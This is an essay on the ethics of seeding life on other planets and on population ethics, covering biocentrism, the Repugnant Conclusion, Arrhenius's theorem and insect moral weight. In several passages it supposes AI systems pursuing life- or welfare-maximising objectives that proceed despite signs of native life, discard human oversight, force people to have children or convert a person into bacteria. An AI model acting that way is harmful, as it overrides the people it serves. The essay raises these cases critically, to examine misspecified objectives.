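He also argues that people who are unsure whether extra life is good have reason to support seeding. They might think that more life is always better, that each addition matters less than the one before, or that extra life makes no difference. Seeding does some good on the first two views and only wastes money on the third. His conclusion follows only if extra life can't make the universe worse, which is a fourth possibility if seeded planets could contain vast suffering.

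### How the answer depends on the view of value

Sivula then varies the second and third premises together. He compares anthropocentrism, strong biocentrism, which is the ordinary kind, and a weak biocentrism that gives value in itself only to more complex life. Where a weak biocentrist draws the line varies, so someone who cares only about beings that can feel would count as one. His verdicts, before he considers any harm that seeding might do, are roughly these:

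| View of value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | The galaxy is full of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Weak case for seeding | Weak case | Weak case |
| Weak biocentrism | Strong case | Strong case | Weak case, unless life from Earth is special |
| Strong biocentrism | Very strong case | Depends on whether diversity or quantity matters | Unclear |

An anthropocentrist might still favour seeding if it inspired people or made them feel less alone in the universe. But she would probably rather spend the money on preventing human extinction.

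The bottom right-hand cell is unclear because strong biocentrists disagree about what to do with the life they value. Those who want life to exist have no reason to seed a galaxy already full of it, while those who want as much life as possible should keep seeding. Koberlein (2025), in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, describes another version of strong biocentrism that values variety. On this view, it may be right to seed other worlds as a last resort to save Earth's life, but not simply to spread it.

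People who value whole ecosystems could also support or oppose seeding. It creates new ecosystems, but the philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that even lifeless planets such as Jupiter have an integrity that deserves respect. Charles Cockell replies by asking whether you would destroy a planet with life or one without if you had to choose. Most people would spare the living one, which suggests that living planets are worth more. But this doesn't show that anyone should convert the others, just as choosing to save a child before a painting doesn't show that we should replace paintings with children.

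The table helps a judge see which discoveries would matter. If astronomers found complex life on many planets, a weak biocentrist would have much less reason to support seeding, but an anthropocentrist's reasons would hardly change.

### The danger to native life

A planet that looks lifeless may still have life. *Directed Panspermia Using Interstellar Comets*, a 2022 paper by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden, proposes putting microbes on comets passing through the solar system. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) reports the four dangers they list. Native life might be so sparse that the introduced microbes wipe it out before anyone detects it. It might be abundant but leave chemical traces that nobody recognises. The introduced microbes might starve it by using up its resources. A comet that seeds a barren planet might later contaminate an inhabited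 one, since its long-term path is almost impossible to predict.

One reply is to aim for places where life has not had time to start. Makukov and shCherbak (2014), in *Space ethics to test directed panspermia*, accept that a lack of visible signs of life is not enough, and recommend newborn planets or, better still, collapsing gas clouds that will form star clusters. Such a cluster breaks up within a few million years, so its planets would carry the seeded life across the galaxy. Targeting such young places makes the mission less likely to kill anything, but it could prevent native life from ever arising there. Sivula points out that someone who values diversity should mind this, because life with a separate origin might be totally different from ours. The scattering would also make any mistake impossible to contain.

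Gros suggests looking for planets where life can survive but cannot begin. Small red stars start out much brighter than they end up, and can take hundreds of millions of years to dim. During that time, their planets may be so hot that water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it. The hydrogen escapes into space and most of the oxygen stays behind. With oxygen present, the ingredients of cells take about thirteen times more energy to build, and the oxygen might also disrupt the chemistry that starts life. If so, the galaxy may contain many habitable but sterile planets. Gros says this needs a lot more research.

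An oxygen-rich atmosphere could be a sign of life or a reason to expect none, and a probe would have to determine which. In 2016 Gros advised against seeding oxygen-rich planets because they could be expected to develop complex life on their own. In 2019 he called such planets prime targets, provided that the oxygen dates from their early history and has kept life from starting.

The other reply is to check for life on arrival. Gros's 2016 plan was to cancel the seeding if the craft detected higher life forms from orbit. He was less sure about cancelling for native microbes, and noted that nobody protects microbes on Earth. By 2019 he wanted to cancel if the craft detected any life at all, though he admitted that very sparse life is hard to rule out, even on Mars. The stricter rule is more consistent, because someone who sends microbes to a planet for what they might become can hardly dismiss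 the microbes already there, unless she is confident that they will never evolve into more complex life.

Gros would leave the final decision to an AI on board, which he says may seem imprudent now but perhaps not in a few decades. If the AI's score counted only planets successfully seeded, cancelling after a thousand-year journey would score zero, so it would have an incentive to go ahead despite uncertain signs of native life. The rule about native life would therefore have to be a side constraint that states how confident the AI must be that the planet is lifeless. The one-kilogram capsule with a heat-sensitive catch could not check for life at all.

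Centauri Dreams also mentions a "kill switch" that would destroy the introduced organisms if the planet turned out to be inhabited. This seems unlikely to work for long, because if a mutation disabled the switch in any microbe, that microbe would survive and multiply, and its descendants would take over.

Sivula thinks better technology could reduce the danger to native life to an acceptable level. He worries more that seeded planets would multiply suffering, which is the main reason he advises humanity not to seed any until further research shows whether they would. In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) still holds that seeding could turn out extremely good or extremely bad, and still recommends caution.

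### Weighing life against welfare

Soryl and Sandberg contrast biocentrism with welfarism, the view that what matters is how good lives are for the beings who live them. One author leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism. A biocentrist has reason to favour seeding other planets because it makes life more abundant and protects it against a catastrophe on Earth. A welfarist can also welcome new life, but only if it goes well, and billions of years of natural selection might produce astronomical suffering.

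Some writers recommend a temporary moratorium on sending life to other planets, at least until people can predict the long-term results. They cite uncertainty about the facts and about which moral view is right, the difficulty of undoing a mistake, and the lack of any worldwide agreement on using the technology. The lack of agreement matters more if a wealthy individual could launch a mission alone.

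This example uses invented numbers to show how such a judgement works. Suppose a judge is 40% confident in biocentrism, 40% in welfarism and 20% in anthropocentrism. Not seeding scores zero. Under biocentrism, seeding scores 100 if life is otherwise rare and zero if it is common, and the judge thinks these equally likely. Under welfarism, seeding scores 100 if enjoyment outweighs suffering on the seeded planet and −100 if suffering outweighs enjoyment, and the judge puts the chance of the bad result at 60%. Under anthropocentrism, seeding scores −1 because it wastes resources.

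| View | Confidence | Average score for seeding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biocentrism | 40% | 50% × 100 = 50 | +20 |
| Welfarism | 40% | 40% × 100 − 60% × 100 = −20 | −8 |
| Anthropocentrism | 20% | −1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | **+11.8** |

So the judge should seed, even though she expects the planet to contain more suffering than enjoyment. But the result is fragile:

| Change to the numbers | New total | Decision |
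|---|---|---|
| Wasted resources cost 10 points instead of 1 | +10 | Seed |
| Suffering prevails with 75% probability instead of 60% | −0.2 | Don't seed |
| Life is rare with 20% probability instead of 50% | −0.2 | Don't seed |
| Confidence is 20% in biocentrism and 60% in welfarism | −2.2 | Don't seed |
| A planet of suffering scores −200 instead of −100 | −12.2 | Don't seed |

Nobody can currently say whether the chance that suffering prevails is nearer 60% or 75%. People also disagree about whether a planet full of misery is as bad as a happy one is good, or twice as bad. Reasonable people could therefore agree on all the biology and engineering and still reach opposite decisions about whether to send life.

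A deeper problem with the table is that it puts different moral views on one scale. Giving 100 points to both the biocentrist's living planet and the welfarist's happy one was an arbitrary choice. The method also gives most of the influence to whichever view has the largest numbers. A judge who was 90% confident in anthropocentrism, and split the rest equally among the other views, would still get a total of +0.6 and decide to launch. Some people will take that result as a reason to distrust the method.

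An AI with a life-maximising objective would have no such difficulty, because it would use only the biocentric row. Its reason for spreading life would not depend on life being rare. Under Mautner's BIOTA, for instance, a living planet adds as much to the score in a galaxy full of life as in an otherwise lifeless one.

### Waiting, and the risk of losing the chance

A judge can also wait and learn more. Suppose a century of research would show whether suffering prevails on seeded planets. The original numbers give a 60% chance that it does. Seeding would then score 20 − 40 − 0.2 = −20.2, so she would not launch. If enjoyment prevails, which has a 40% chance, seeding would score 20 + 40 − 0.2 = 59.8. Waiting is therefore worth 40% of 59.8, or 23.9, about twice as much as launching now.

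This assumes that people will still be able to launch in a century, which Sivula's fourth premise puts in doubt. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the next century, and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of an even chance that civilisation collapses during this one. A one in six risk of permanently losing the ability to launch reduces the value of waiting to 19.9. A one in two risk reduces it to 12.0, which is still very slightly better than launching now, and a collapsed civilisation might recover.

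A more serious weakness is that the research might fail. If the risk of losing the opportunity is one in six, waiting is better only if the century's research has at least a one in five chance of settling the question. Biologists may well learn much more about how fish and insects feel, but it is harder to see how they would learn what animals will evolve on a planet that has none. Soryl and Sandberg's moratorium could therefore last a very long time if it continues until people can predict the outcome.

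Sandberg also warns of "cosmic time pressure". The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and according to Centauri Dreams he and Soryl calculate that about three galaxies, with roughly a billion potentially habitable planets, move permanently out of reach every year. If three billion galaxies are still within reach, waiting a century loses one ten-millionth of them. Only a craft travelling close to the speed of light could ever reach the galaxies at the edge, so the delay makes no difference to Gros's slow probes. The loss matters mainly to someone who wants as much life as possible, rather than someone who only wants life to survive.

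People could prepare the capsules now and launch them only if extinction looked certain. For a biocentrist, this would keep most of the benefit of waiting, with much less risk of losing everything. But Soryl and Sandberg want a moratorium on developing the technology as well as using it, and a stock of finished capsules would make it easier for someone to launch without permission. The plan also would not answer the welfarist's objection, because a disaster on Earth would not make life on the new planet any happier.

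Another compromise would be to launch one of Gros's craft, do the research during its 1,300-year journey, and cancel the seeding by radio if the answer were bad. Gros prefers a craft that needs no further contact, because he doubts that any institution could keep such a commitment for so long. He is probably right, and if people forgot about the craft, it would seed the planet whatever they had learned.

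### Keeping Earth's own biosphere alive

People who want life to last can also try to prolong it on Earth. The Sun grows about 1% brighter every 100 million years. As the planet warms, rocks will draw carbon dioxide out of the air faster, until ordinary photosynthesis becomes impossible. Eventually the oceans will evaporate. Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, review the published estimates and take 1.2 billion years as a plausible figure for how long the biosphere has left.

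They think that a technological civilisation could add at least another billion years. One method would be a swarm of sunshades between the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight will increase by just under 10% over the next billion years, so the swarm would need to grow by only one 100-metre by 100-metre section a year.

Some ecocentrists regard industrial civilisation as so destructive that they would welcome its collapse. Jebari and Sandberg argue that this is a mistake even by ecocentric standards, because only an industrial civilisation can save the biosphere from an early end. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, but relying on that would be a gamble. They compare civilisation to chemotherapy for a slow cancer. It may harm the patient and there is no need to start today, but it would be rash to throw away the only treatment.

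Their argument does not require anyone to believe that more life is better, so an ecocentrist can support the sunshades without supporting the capsules. Most ecocentric philosophers, they say, want to protect existing ecosystems, and for them life on another planet could not make up for the destruction of life on this one. On Rolston's view, part of an ecosystem's value comes from its particular history, which a new planet cannot continue. Some ecocentrists do want to spread life, and *Greening the Universe* calls bringing the universe to life humanity's greatest future achievement.

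One objection is that civilisation might destroy the biosphere long before the Sun does. Jebari and Sandberg reply that the biosphere's destruction is almost certain without intervention, whereas even the worst nuclear winter in the literature would not destroy it. They concede that they can't prove people are more likely to save the biosphere than to destroy it. Their reply also sets a low standard, because a biosphere can survive while losing most of what ecocentrists love about it. For example, a sunshade built in 500 million years would not help a coral reef that dies this century. An ecocentrist who accepts the argument therefore still has strong reason to want a much less destructive civilisation.

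They also consider the objection that a longer-lived biosphere means more animal suffering. They answer that people may have a duty to help wild animals, which would be another reason for civilisation to continue. This answer is reasonable if people do help, but the sunshades would prolong the suffering whether or not people helped.

Jebari and Sandberg argue only that human civilisation is currently necessary, which matters for anyone considering an ecocentric AI. They suggest that self-replicating machines could one day maintain the shades by mining asteroids for materials. Once an AI could do that by itself, an ecocentrist who valued only the biosphere would no longer need people. Jebari and Sandberg do want humans to oversee such a project because a mistake could be irreversible, but that practical reason would disappear if the AI made fewer mistakes than the people overseeing it.

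## Checking whether more lives make a better world

A goal of multiplying life or minds assumes that creating someone with a good life makes the world better. Bostrom's argument that every delay in settling space wastes an astronomical number of lives assumes this too. If an AI could fill the asteroids with people and hardly any of them suffered, whether that was a good use of the asteroids would depend on this assumption. Philosophers and economists disagree about it in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

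### Four ways to compare populations

Let *n* be the number of people who ever live in an outcome, and *w*ᵢ the welfare of person *i* over her whole life. Zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The total view adds up everyone's welfare:

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ.

The average view divides that sum by the number of people:

*V* = (Σ *w*ᵢ) / *n*.

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* for each person, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*:

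*V* = Σ (*w*ᵢ − *c*).

The person-affecting view, which has no formula of this kind, holds that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson introduced this principle to avoid concluding that people have a duty to bring others into existence, as Carter (2005) explains in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*.

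An example with invented welfare scores shows how far apart these views are. In the small world, 10 billion people have excellent lives, each scored at 80. In the large world, 6 × 10¹⁵ people, as many as Mautner thought the asteroids could support, have lives barely worth living, each scored at 0.001.

| View | Small world | Large world | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹² | Large |
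| Average | 80 | 0.001 | Small |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 1 | 7.9 × 10¹¹ | −6 × 10¹⁵ | Small |
| Person-affecting | No score | No score | Depends on who already exists |

On the person-affecting view, if the two worlds have nobody in common, neither is worse for anyone. But if the 10 billion people are alive now and an AI would take nearly everything from them to make room for the rest, the large world is worse for them.

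If the people in the asteroids lived as well as Mautner expects, with a welfare of 80, total welfare would be 600,000 times that of the small world, but average welfare would be the same. So someone who accepts the average view has no reason to fill the asteroids, even with very happy people.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view favours the large world because enough people can make up for any loss of quality. If *n* people each have welfare *w*, any population of more than *nw*/ε people at positive welfare ε has a larger total, however small ε is. At welfare 0.001, 8 × 10¹⁴ people are enough to exceed the small world's total.

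Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He imagined these people living on nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out another way to reach this conclusion, without assuming the total view. For example, we could add 10 billion people at welfare 40 to the small world without affecting anyone else. The new people have decent lives and nobody loses anything, so it is hard to see how this makes things worse. If we then give all 20 billion people a welfare of 65, up from an average of 60, total welfare, average welfare and equality all improve. It seems to follow that 20 billion people at 65 are better than 10 billion at 80.

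The same two steps can be repeated from there. After 55 rounds there are 3.6 × 10²⁶ people, each with welfare just below 0.001. If each round makes the world better, the last world is better than the first. Someone could stop the argument by refusing to add the extra people at the start, but then she has to say that adding 10 billion decent lives would make the world worse.

An AI maximising total welfare would not necessarily make everyone's life barely worth living, because keeping each person alive takes resources. Suppose a person needs one unit of resources to reach zero welfare, and that with *r* units her welfare is 10 × √(*r* − 1). Each person in the small world then needs 65 units, or 650 billion units altogether. With the same resources, the AI would get the highest total by giving each person two units. That would support 325 billion people at welfare 10, and their total welfare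 would be about four times that of the small world.

So the AI would greatly reduce the standard of living, though not to the lowest level, and it would need people to have far more children, whether or not they wanted them. With a critical level of 10, the best world would have about 95 billion people at welfare 24. If the AI maximised average welfare instead, it would give everything to one person.

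### Adding terrible lives

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, discusses a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger world also contains people whose lives are terrible. On the total view, this larger world is still better than a world of excellent lives if it has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

The large world's total is 5.2 × 10¹² higher than the small world's, so an AI could add 64 billion miserable people at −80 to the large world and its total would still be higher. Those added people would outnumber the small world's population by more than six to one.

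Arrhenius points out that someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one. But a fixed extra weight is not enough. If suffering counts double, the large world can contain only 32 billion terrible lives before it becomes the worse world, but a world with more barely good lives could contain more. To avoid the conclusion altogether, one has to hold that some amount of suffering outweighs any number of barely good lives.

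Spreading wild ecosystems could produce worlds somewhat like this. In Browning and Veit's calculation for cod, a few long, barely pleasant lives outweighed the suffering of a very large number of young that died in agony. Someone who finds the Very Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable has a reason to distrust that calculation even if every number in it is right.

### What the other views cost

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in the example, but it has other strange results. Adding 10 billion people at welfare 20 to the small world would lower the average to 50, while adding a billion people at −80 would lower it only to about 65. On the average view, it is therefore better to create a billion people in agony than 10 billion whose lives are fairly good.

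The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) describes a case of Parfit's that is at least as bad. If everyone's life is constant torture, adding millions of people who are tortured slightly less raises average welfare. The average also depends on whose welfare is counted. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, allows that a population can include everyone who has ever lived. If so, whether it is good to have a child today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

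The average view can also lead to repugnant results. Suppose a trillion people already live at −10, and an AI can add the population of either the small world or the large one. Adding the small world's people would raise the average to about −9.1, while adding the large world's would raise it almost to zero. On the average view, the AI should therefore add the large world's people, whose lives are barely worth living. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every rule they examine for ranking populations leads to some repugnant conclusion.

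The critical-level view has a similar problem with creating suffering. With *c* = 1, each life at 0.001 counts as a loss of almost 1, so adding the large world's population scores about −6 × 10¹⁵. Adding 70 trillion people at −80 scores slightly better. Lowering *c* reduces this problem but allows worse lives to outweigh excellent ones. Even at *c* = 1, a world of about 8 × 10¹⁴ people at 1.001 scores higher than the small world. If *c* were raised to 20, only fairly good lives could outweigh excellent ones, but adding people with welfare of 15, who are glad to be alive, would then make the world worse.

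The person-affecting view gives no reason to multiply lives, which many people will like, but it has trouble with large decisions because they affect who is born. Suppose an AI chooses a source of energy whose waste will poison people 300 years from now. The choice changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after three centuries none of the people alive would have existed under the cleaner option. If their lives are still worth living, the waste has not made any of them worse off. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. Carter has argued elsewhere that people can still harm distant generations, but a simple person-affecting objective would not lead the AI to avoid the poisoning.

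### Arrhenius's theorem

These problems might only mean that nobody has found the right formula yet. Arrhenius proved that no formula can satisfy all of five conditions that seem very hard to reject:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** slightly helping one person is not worth reducing a large enough number of excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
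- **Non-Elitism:** slightly raising one person at the top is not worth keeping a large enough number of people at a lower level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of terrible lives that it would be no better to add than any number of good ones.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

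The total view violates the last condition, and the average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism. A simplified version of the argument, which assumes that each trade-off holds regardless of who else exists, shows how the conditions conflict.

1. Start with some excellent lives and some terrible ones. By Weak Quality Addition, the world gets no better if we replace the excellent lives with more terrible lives and a vast number of lives barely worth living.
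2. By Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism, it gets no better if we then rescue everyone from the terrible lives, at the price of making the vast number very slightly worse off. Everyone's life is now barely worth living.
3. By Non-Elitism, it gets no better if we make a few of these people's lives excellent and lower the rest very slightly again.
4. By Weak Non-Sadism, it gets no better if we replace the people whose lives are barely worth living with the terrible lives from the beginning.

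This leads back to the world we started with. Everyone can lose a little at one of the steps, so Egalitarian Dominance makes that step definitely a change for the worse. The starting world would therefore have to be worse than itself.

Making an AI more intelligent will therefore not produce a formula that avoids all these drawbacks. A superintelligence could find a better argument for giving up one of the five conditions, but it could not satisfy them all.

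One option is to deny that enough small losses of welfare lead from an excellent life to a barely good one. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* notes that extra people can plausibly make up for a small fall in welfare, but less plausibly for a large one. Someone could hold that no number of lives of muzak and potatoes is as good as a single life with love and music in it. But if lives can get worse in tiny steps, this view implies that adding more people can never make up for some small loss, such as one more headache, which is hard to believe.

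Knutsson disagrees that every theory of population is unsatisfactory. He does not think a satisfactory theory has to let one person's happiness make up for another's suffering. This would mean rejecting Non-Extreme Priority when the person who needs help is suffering badly. His position avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion and makes spreading life much harder to justify. It could be a dangerous objective for a maximiser, though, because if happiness can never make up for suffering, a world with nobody in it may well score highest.

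The encyclopedia entry on the Repugnant Conclusion gives three possible responses to the theorems: give up a condition, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain why the theorems matter less than they seem to. In a 2021 joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, a group of philosophers and economists instead agreed that the Repugnant Conclusion gets too much attention and that an acceptable theory does not have to avoid it. Some of them think the conclusion is true, and others think it makes no sense.

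The statement means that a critic cannot reject a life-multiplying goal just by pointing out that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not show that the total view is right. Supporters cannot present the goal as neutral or obvious, because it assumes one answer to a question on which experts disagree. An AI pursuing the goal would impose that answer on everyone.

### What a good life would be for a bacterium

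All these views assume that each life has a welfare score with a meaningful zero. For people, it may not matter exactly where zero is. In an earlier paper, *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius suggests that the problems do not depend on it, as long as a theory of welfare roughly fits our ordinary judgements about the value of life. But we have no ordinary judgements about when it is good to be a bacterium. A person can be glad to be alive or wish she had never been born, but as far as we know a bacterium can't.

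A biocentrist who says that things go well for a bacterium when it grows and divides, and badly when it starves, would still have to decide where zero is, the point above which a life makes the world better. If every living bacterium scores above zero, the total view becomes little more than a way of counting bacteria. If bacteria that die before dividing score below zero, a population that has stopped growing might have a negative total, since about half of its new cells would die without dividing. Whether the total for nearly all the organisms on Earth is positive or negative would then depend on a choice that no observation could check.

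BIOTA, the total view with kilogram-years in place of welfare, avoids this problem because it has no zero point. But it would count the terrible lives in the larger world of the Very Repugnant Conclusion in that world's favour, whereas the total view at least counts them against it.

A critical level is also hard to apply across species. Suppose *c* = 1 on the human scale, and an ant with a very good life has welfare of 0.0001. Every happy ant then makes the world worse, so an AI using this formula would have a reason to get rid of ants. *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* looks for suitable thresholds for different species and proposes an account with two levels. It also discusses whether, if some wild populations are bad, people would have to reduce the number of suffering animals, even when the suffering comes from a natural struggle for survival. Separate thresholds would prevent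 the result about ants, but someone would have to choose one for every kind of creature, and an AI would then have an incentive to produce the kinds with the most generous thresholds.

### Attfield and Carter on extra people and lost species

The Cardiff philosopher Robin Attfield has tried to work out in detail what a biocentrist should maximise. In his biocentric consequentialism, as Carter describes it, people should bring about the greatest balance of value over disvalue. Value lies in the good of every living thing, which is to develop the capacities essential to its kind. For a plant, these are growth and reproduction. Most animals can also move, perceive and feel, and people can also reason and run their own lives.

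Attfield explains in *Reply to Clare Palmer* that he ranks interests both by how basic they are and by how complex the creature's psychology is, so he does not have to say that eating meat is always wrong, although he does object to eating the products of factory farms. He thinks the moral significance of many creatures may be too slight to matter unless the survival of large numbers is at stake.

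In a 2001 review, Carter argued that Attfield's theory leads to what he called the Minimax Implication. Attfield counts the good of people who might exist as well as that of people who do, and he thinks that meeting someone's basic needs usually does more good than further developing a person who is already doing well. It seems to follow that, other things being equal, we should create as many people as possible and give each the lowest acceptable level of development.

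Carter imagines a planet with about as much food as Earth. It could have 1 billion people who develop their capacities greatly, or 25 billion who meet their basic needs but whose intellectual growth is stunted by long-term malnutrition. Carter thinks Attfield has to prefer the 25 billion. If value simply adds up, the larger population has more of it as long as each person develops more than one twenty-fifth as much as each of the 1 billion would.

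The extra people might also take over the habitats of rare plants and animals, which have none of the higher capacities that Attfield ranks first. People would have to preserve the species their own survival depended on, but the theory could require them to let the others die out. Carter calls this a bizarre conclusion for an environmental ethic.

Attfield replied in *Biocentric Consequentialism, Pluralism, and 'The Minimax Implication'* (2003) that his theory does not have these implications. Carter quotes his main reasons. Lives worth living depend on healthy ecosystems, which too many people would damage. Crowding also takes away privacy and the chance to get away from others. If people drove a species to extinction, the world would lose the value of all that species' future members, perhaps over a very long time. Interests such as autonomy take priority when they are in danger, but only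 a creature that already exists can have an interest in danger, so this gives no priority to creating extra people.

Carter replied in 2005 that the point about existing creatures is arbitrary, since Attfield counts the value of a possible plant in full but does not give a possible person's autonomy its usual priority. Carter is right, because the exception removes the unwelcome result but nothing else in the theory supports it.

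A further argument, about future members of a species, is that if the needs of people living now outweigh the interests of the animals they displace, the same should be true in every later generation. Attfield replied that humans may die out long before the species they are destroying would have. Carter objects that this relies on a guess about how long each would last, and that our descendants might evolve greater capacities than ours, which would give human needs even more weight.

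Carter objects more broadly that Attfield's other defences depend on facts that could have been different. A good moral theory, he thinks, should rule out the 25 billion malnourished people even on a planet that could support them. In *Biocentric Consequentialism and Value-Pluralism* (2005), Attfield answered that merely conceivable cases do not undermine his theory, and that in the real world it favours a sustainable human population small enough for most other species to survive.

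Attfield's answer is reasonable for a government planning for the next century, but it is much less reassuring when applied to an advanced AI, which might be able to change the facts he relies on. If machines could recycle air and water and grow all the food, people's lives would no longer depend on wild ecosystems. The AI could then build something very close to Carter's planet. The loss of wild creatures would still count against this, but Attfield ranks their interests below people's, so enough extra people could outweigh it.

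Carter prefers to keep several values and let the rate of exchange between them vary depending on how much of each we have. Someone with three potatoes and no grapes might give up one potato for five grapes, want twenty for the next, and refuse to trade the last for any number. Similarly, Carter thinks there may be a loss of natural ecosystems that no gain for people could make up for, and vice versa. He also thinks such trade-offs can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. His approach seems closer to how people choose, but Arrhenius's theorem still applies to the way it ranks populations by welfare, so it too would have to break one of the five conditions.

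### Whether small lives could outweigh people

Small creatures may be so numerous that together they matter more than humanity, even if each counts for almost nothing. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) starts from two claims that many people would find reasonable: that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of an average person's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would matter as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the present human population.

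The same arithmetic applies to smaller choices. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will hit either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people. If there is also only a 10% chance that ants feel anything, the colony counts for one person, and it makes no difference which way you send the trolley.

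This calculation does not show that more insects would be better. If most insects have bad lives, their great numbers would be a reason to want fewer of them. The calculation also depends on adding up feelings across creatures, which someone who rejects the total view can refuse to do. But an AI that maximised total welfare would have to add them up, and small errors in its estimate of what an insect feels could determine what happened to humanity.

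Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review three books that come close to such conclusions and then retreat to more moderate ones. In *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo takes seriously the idea that all beings with moral standing have an equal stake in life. If that is true and ants have moral standing, a trolley should hit a human stranger rather than two ants. In an earlier article, Sebo accepted what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion": if an ant population would have more pleasure in total than a human one, we should choose the ants, other things being equal.

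Sebo gives several practical answers. Insects may not have good lives overall, since so many die young, and they might do worse without people to look after them. People may also one day settle the galaxy and create far more happy beings than they could by giving up their place now. They also know better how to help those near them, have special duties to some of them, and need to take care of themselves to help anyone else.

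These are good reasons for people not to sacrifice themselves for ants today. But most of them depend on people being useful helpers, and a capable AI might not need their help. Special duties would still favour people, but only if the AI's objective included those duties. Sebo thinks the best long-run population will probably not consist of beings like us. It may be a much larger number of much smaller beings, or a few enormous ones.

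Microbes make the problem worse. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that bacteria can feel, and that if they can, each has a millionth of a person's capacity for feeling. The 5 × 10¹⁶ bacteria that an AI could make from one person would then have a combined expected capacity fifty times hers. If the AI expected their feelings to be pleasant, it would have a reason to turn her into bacteria. Sebo calls this kind of reasoning "Pascal's bugging". He does not think he has to devote his life to the microbes in his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear what in his principles allows him to neglect them.

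Jonathan Birch has a stronger defence. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he argues that people should avoid causing gratuitous suffering and should take proportionate precautions wherever there is a realistic possibility that a creature can feel. He includes all adult insects but dismisses claims about bacteria as speculative. This duty concerns how people treat creatures and doesn't require them to maximise a total. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that it may allow a distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Someone who follows Birch can save her neighbour from the trolley without first calculating the combined moral weight of the ants.

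Birch would have panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that such panels would favour people. They calculate that if seats depended on each species' numbers, its chance of being sentient and how much it could feel, insects would get about a hundred seats for every seat given to humans. Birch can reply that the panels decide what people may reasonably ask of one another, not which species has the most feeling in total. But he would still have to explain why people's decisions should bind an AI told to care about every sentient being equally.

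In *Animals, Robots, Gods*, the anthropologist Webb Keane starts from the many ways cultures relate to animals, gods and machines, rather than from sentience, and thinks that ethics is always part of a way of life. On this approach, nobody has to put a calculation about ants above the bonds between neighbours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that it still matters whether the ant or the machine can feel, because a culture can thrive while treating some of those within it terribly.

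They take no position on whether to accept these radical conclusions or to reject the principles that lead to them. Many readers will have more confidence in their belief that a person matters more than two ants than in any principle about adding up welfare, and they can reasonably give up the principle. These readers may say that people come first because human minds are so much richer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that this argument could also lead to the conclusion that people don't come first, since engineers may one day build minds richer than ours.

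## Testing goals of spreading intelligence, consciousness or energy use through space

An expansion objective is a goal of spreading intelligence, consciousness, civilisation or energy use through the universe. Its supporters want to spread things that think, rather than microbes, and some want AI to fill the universe with minds richer than ours. Companies have already started on the equipment. In November 2026, US regulators authorised Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX to put up to a million AI data centres into orbit by 2040, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026).

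### The lives lost by waiting

The best-known argument for settling space concerns people who will never exist if nobody does it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are using up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. To estimate the loss, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is therefore

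10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also imagines 10 billion ordinary humans around each star, in which case delay loses more than ten trillion lives a second.

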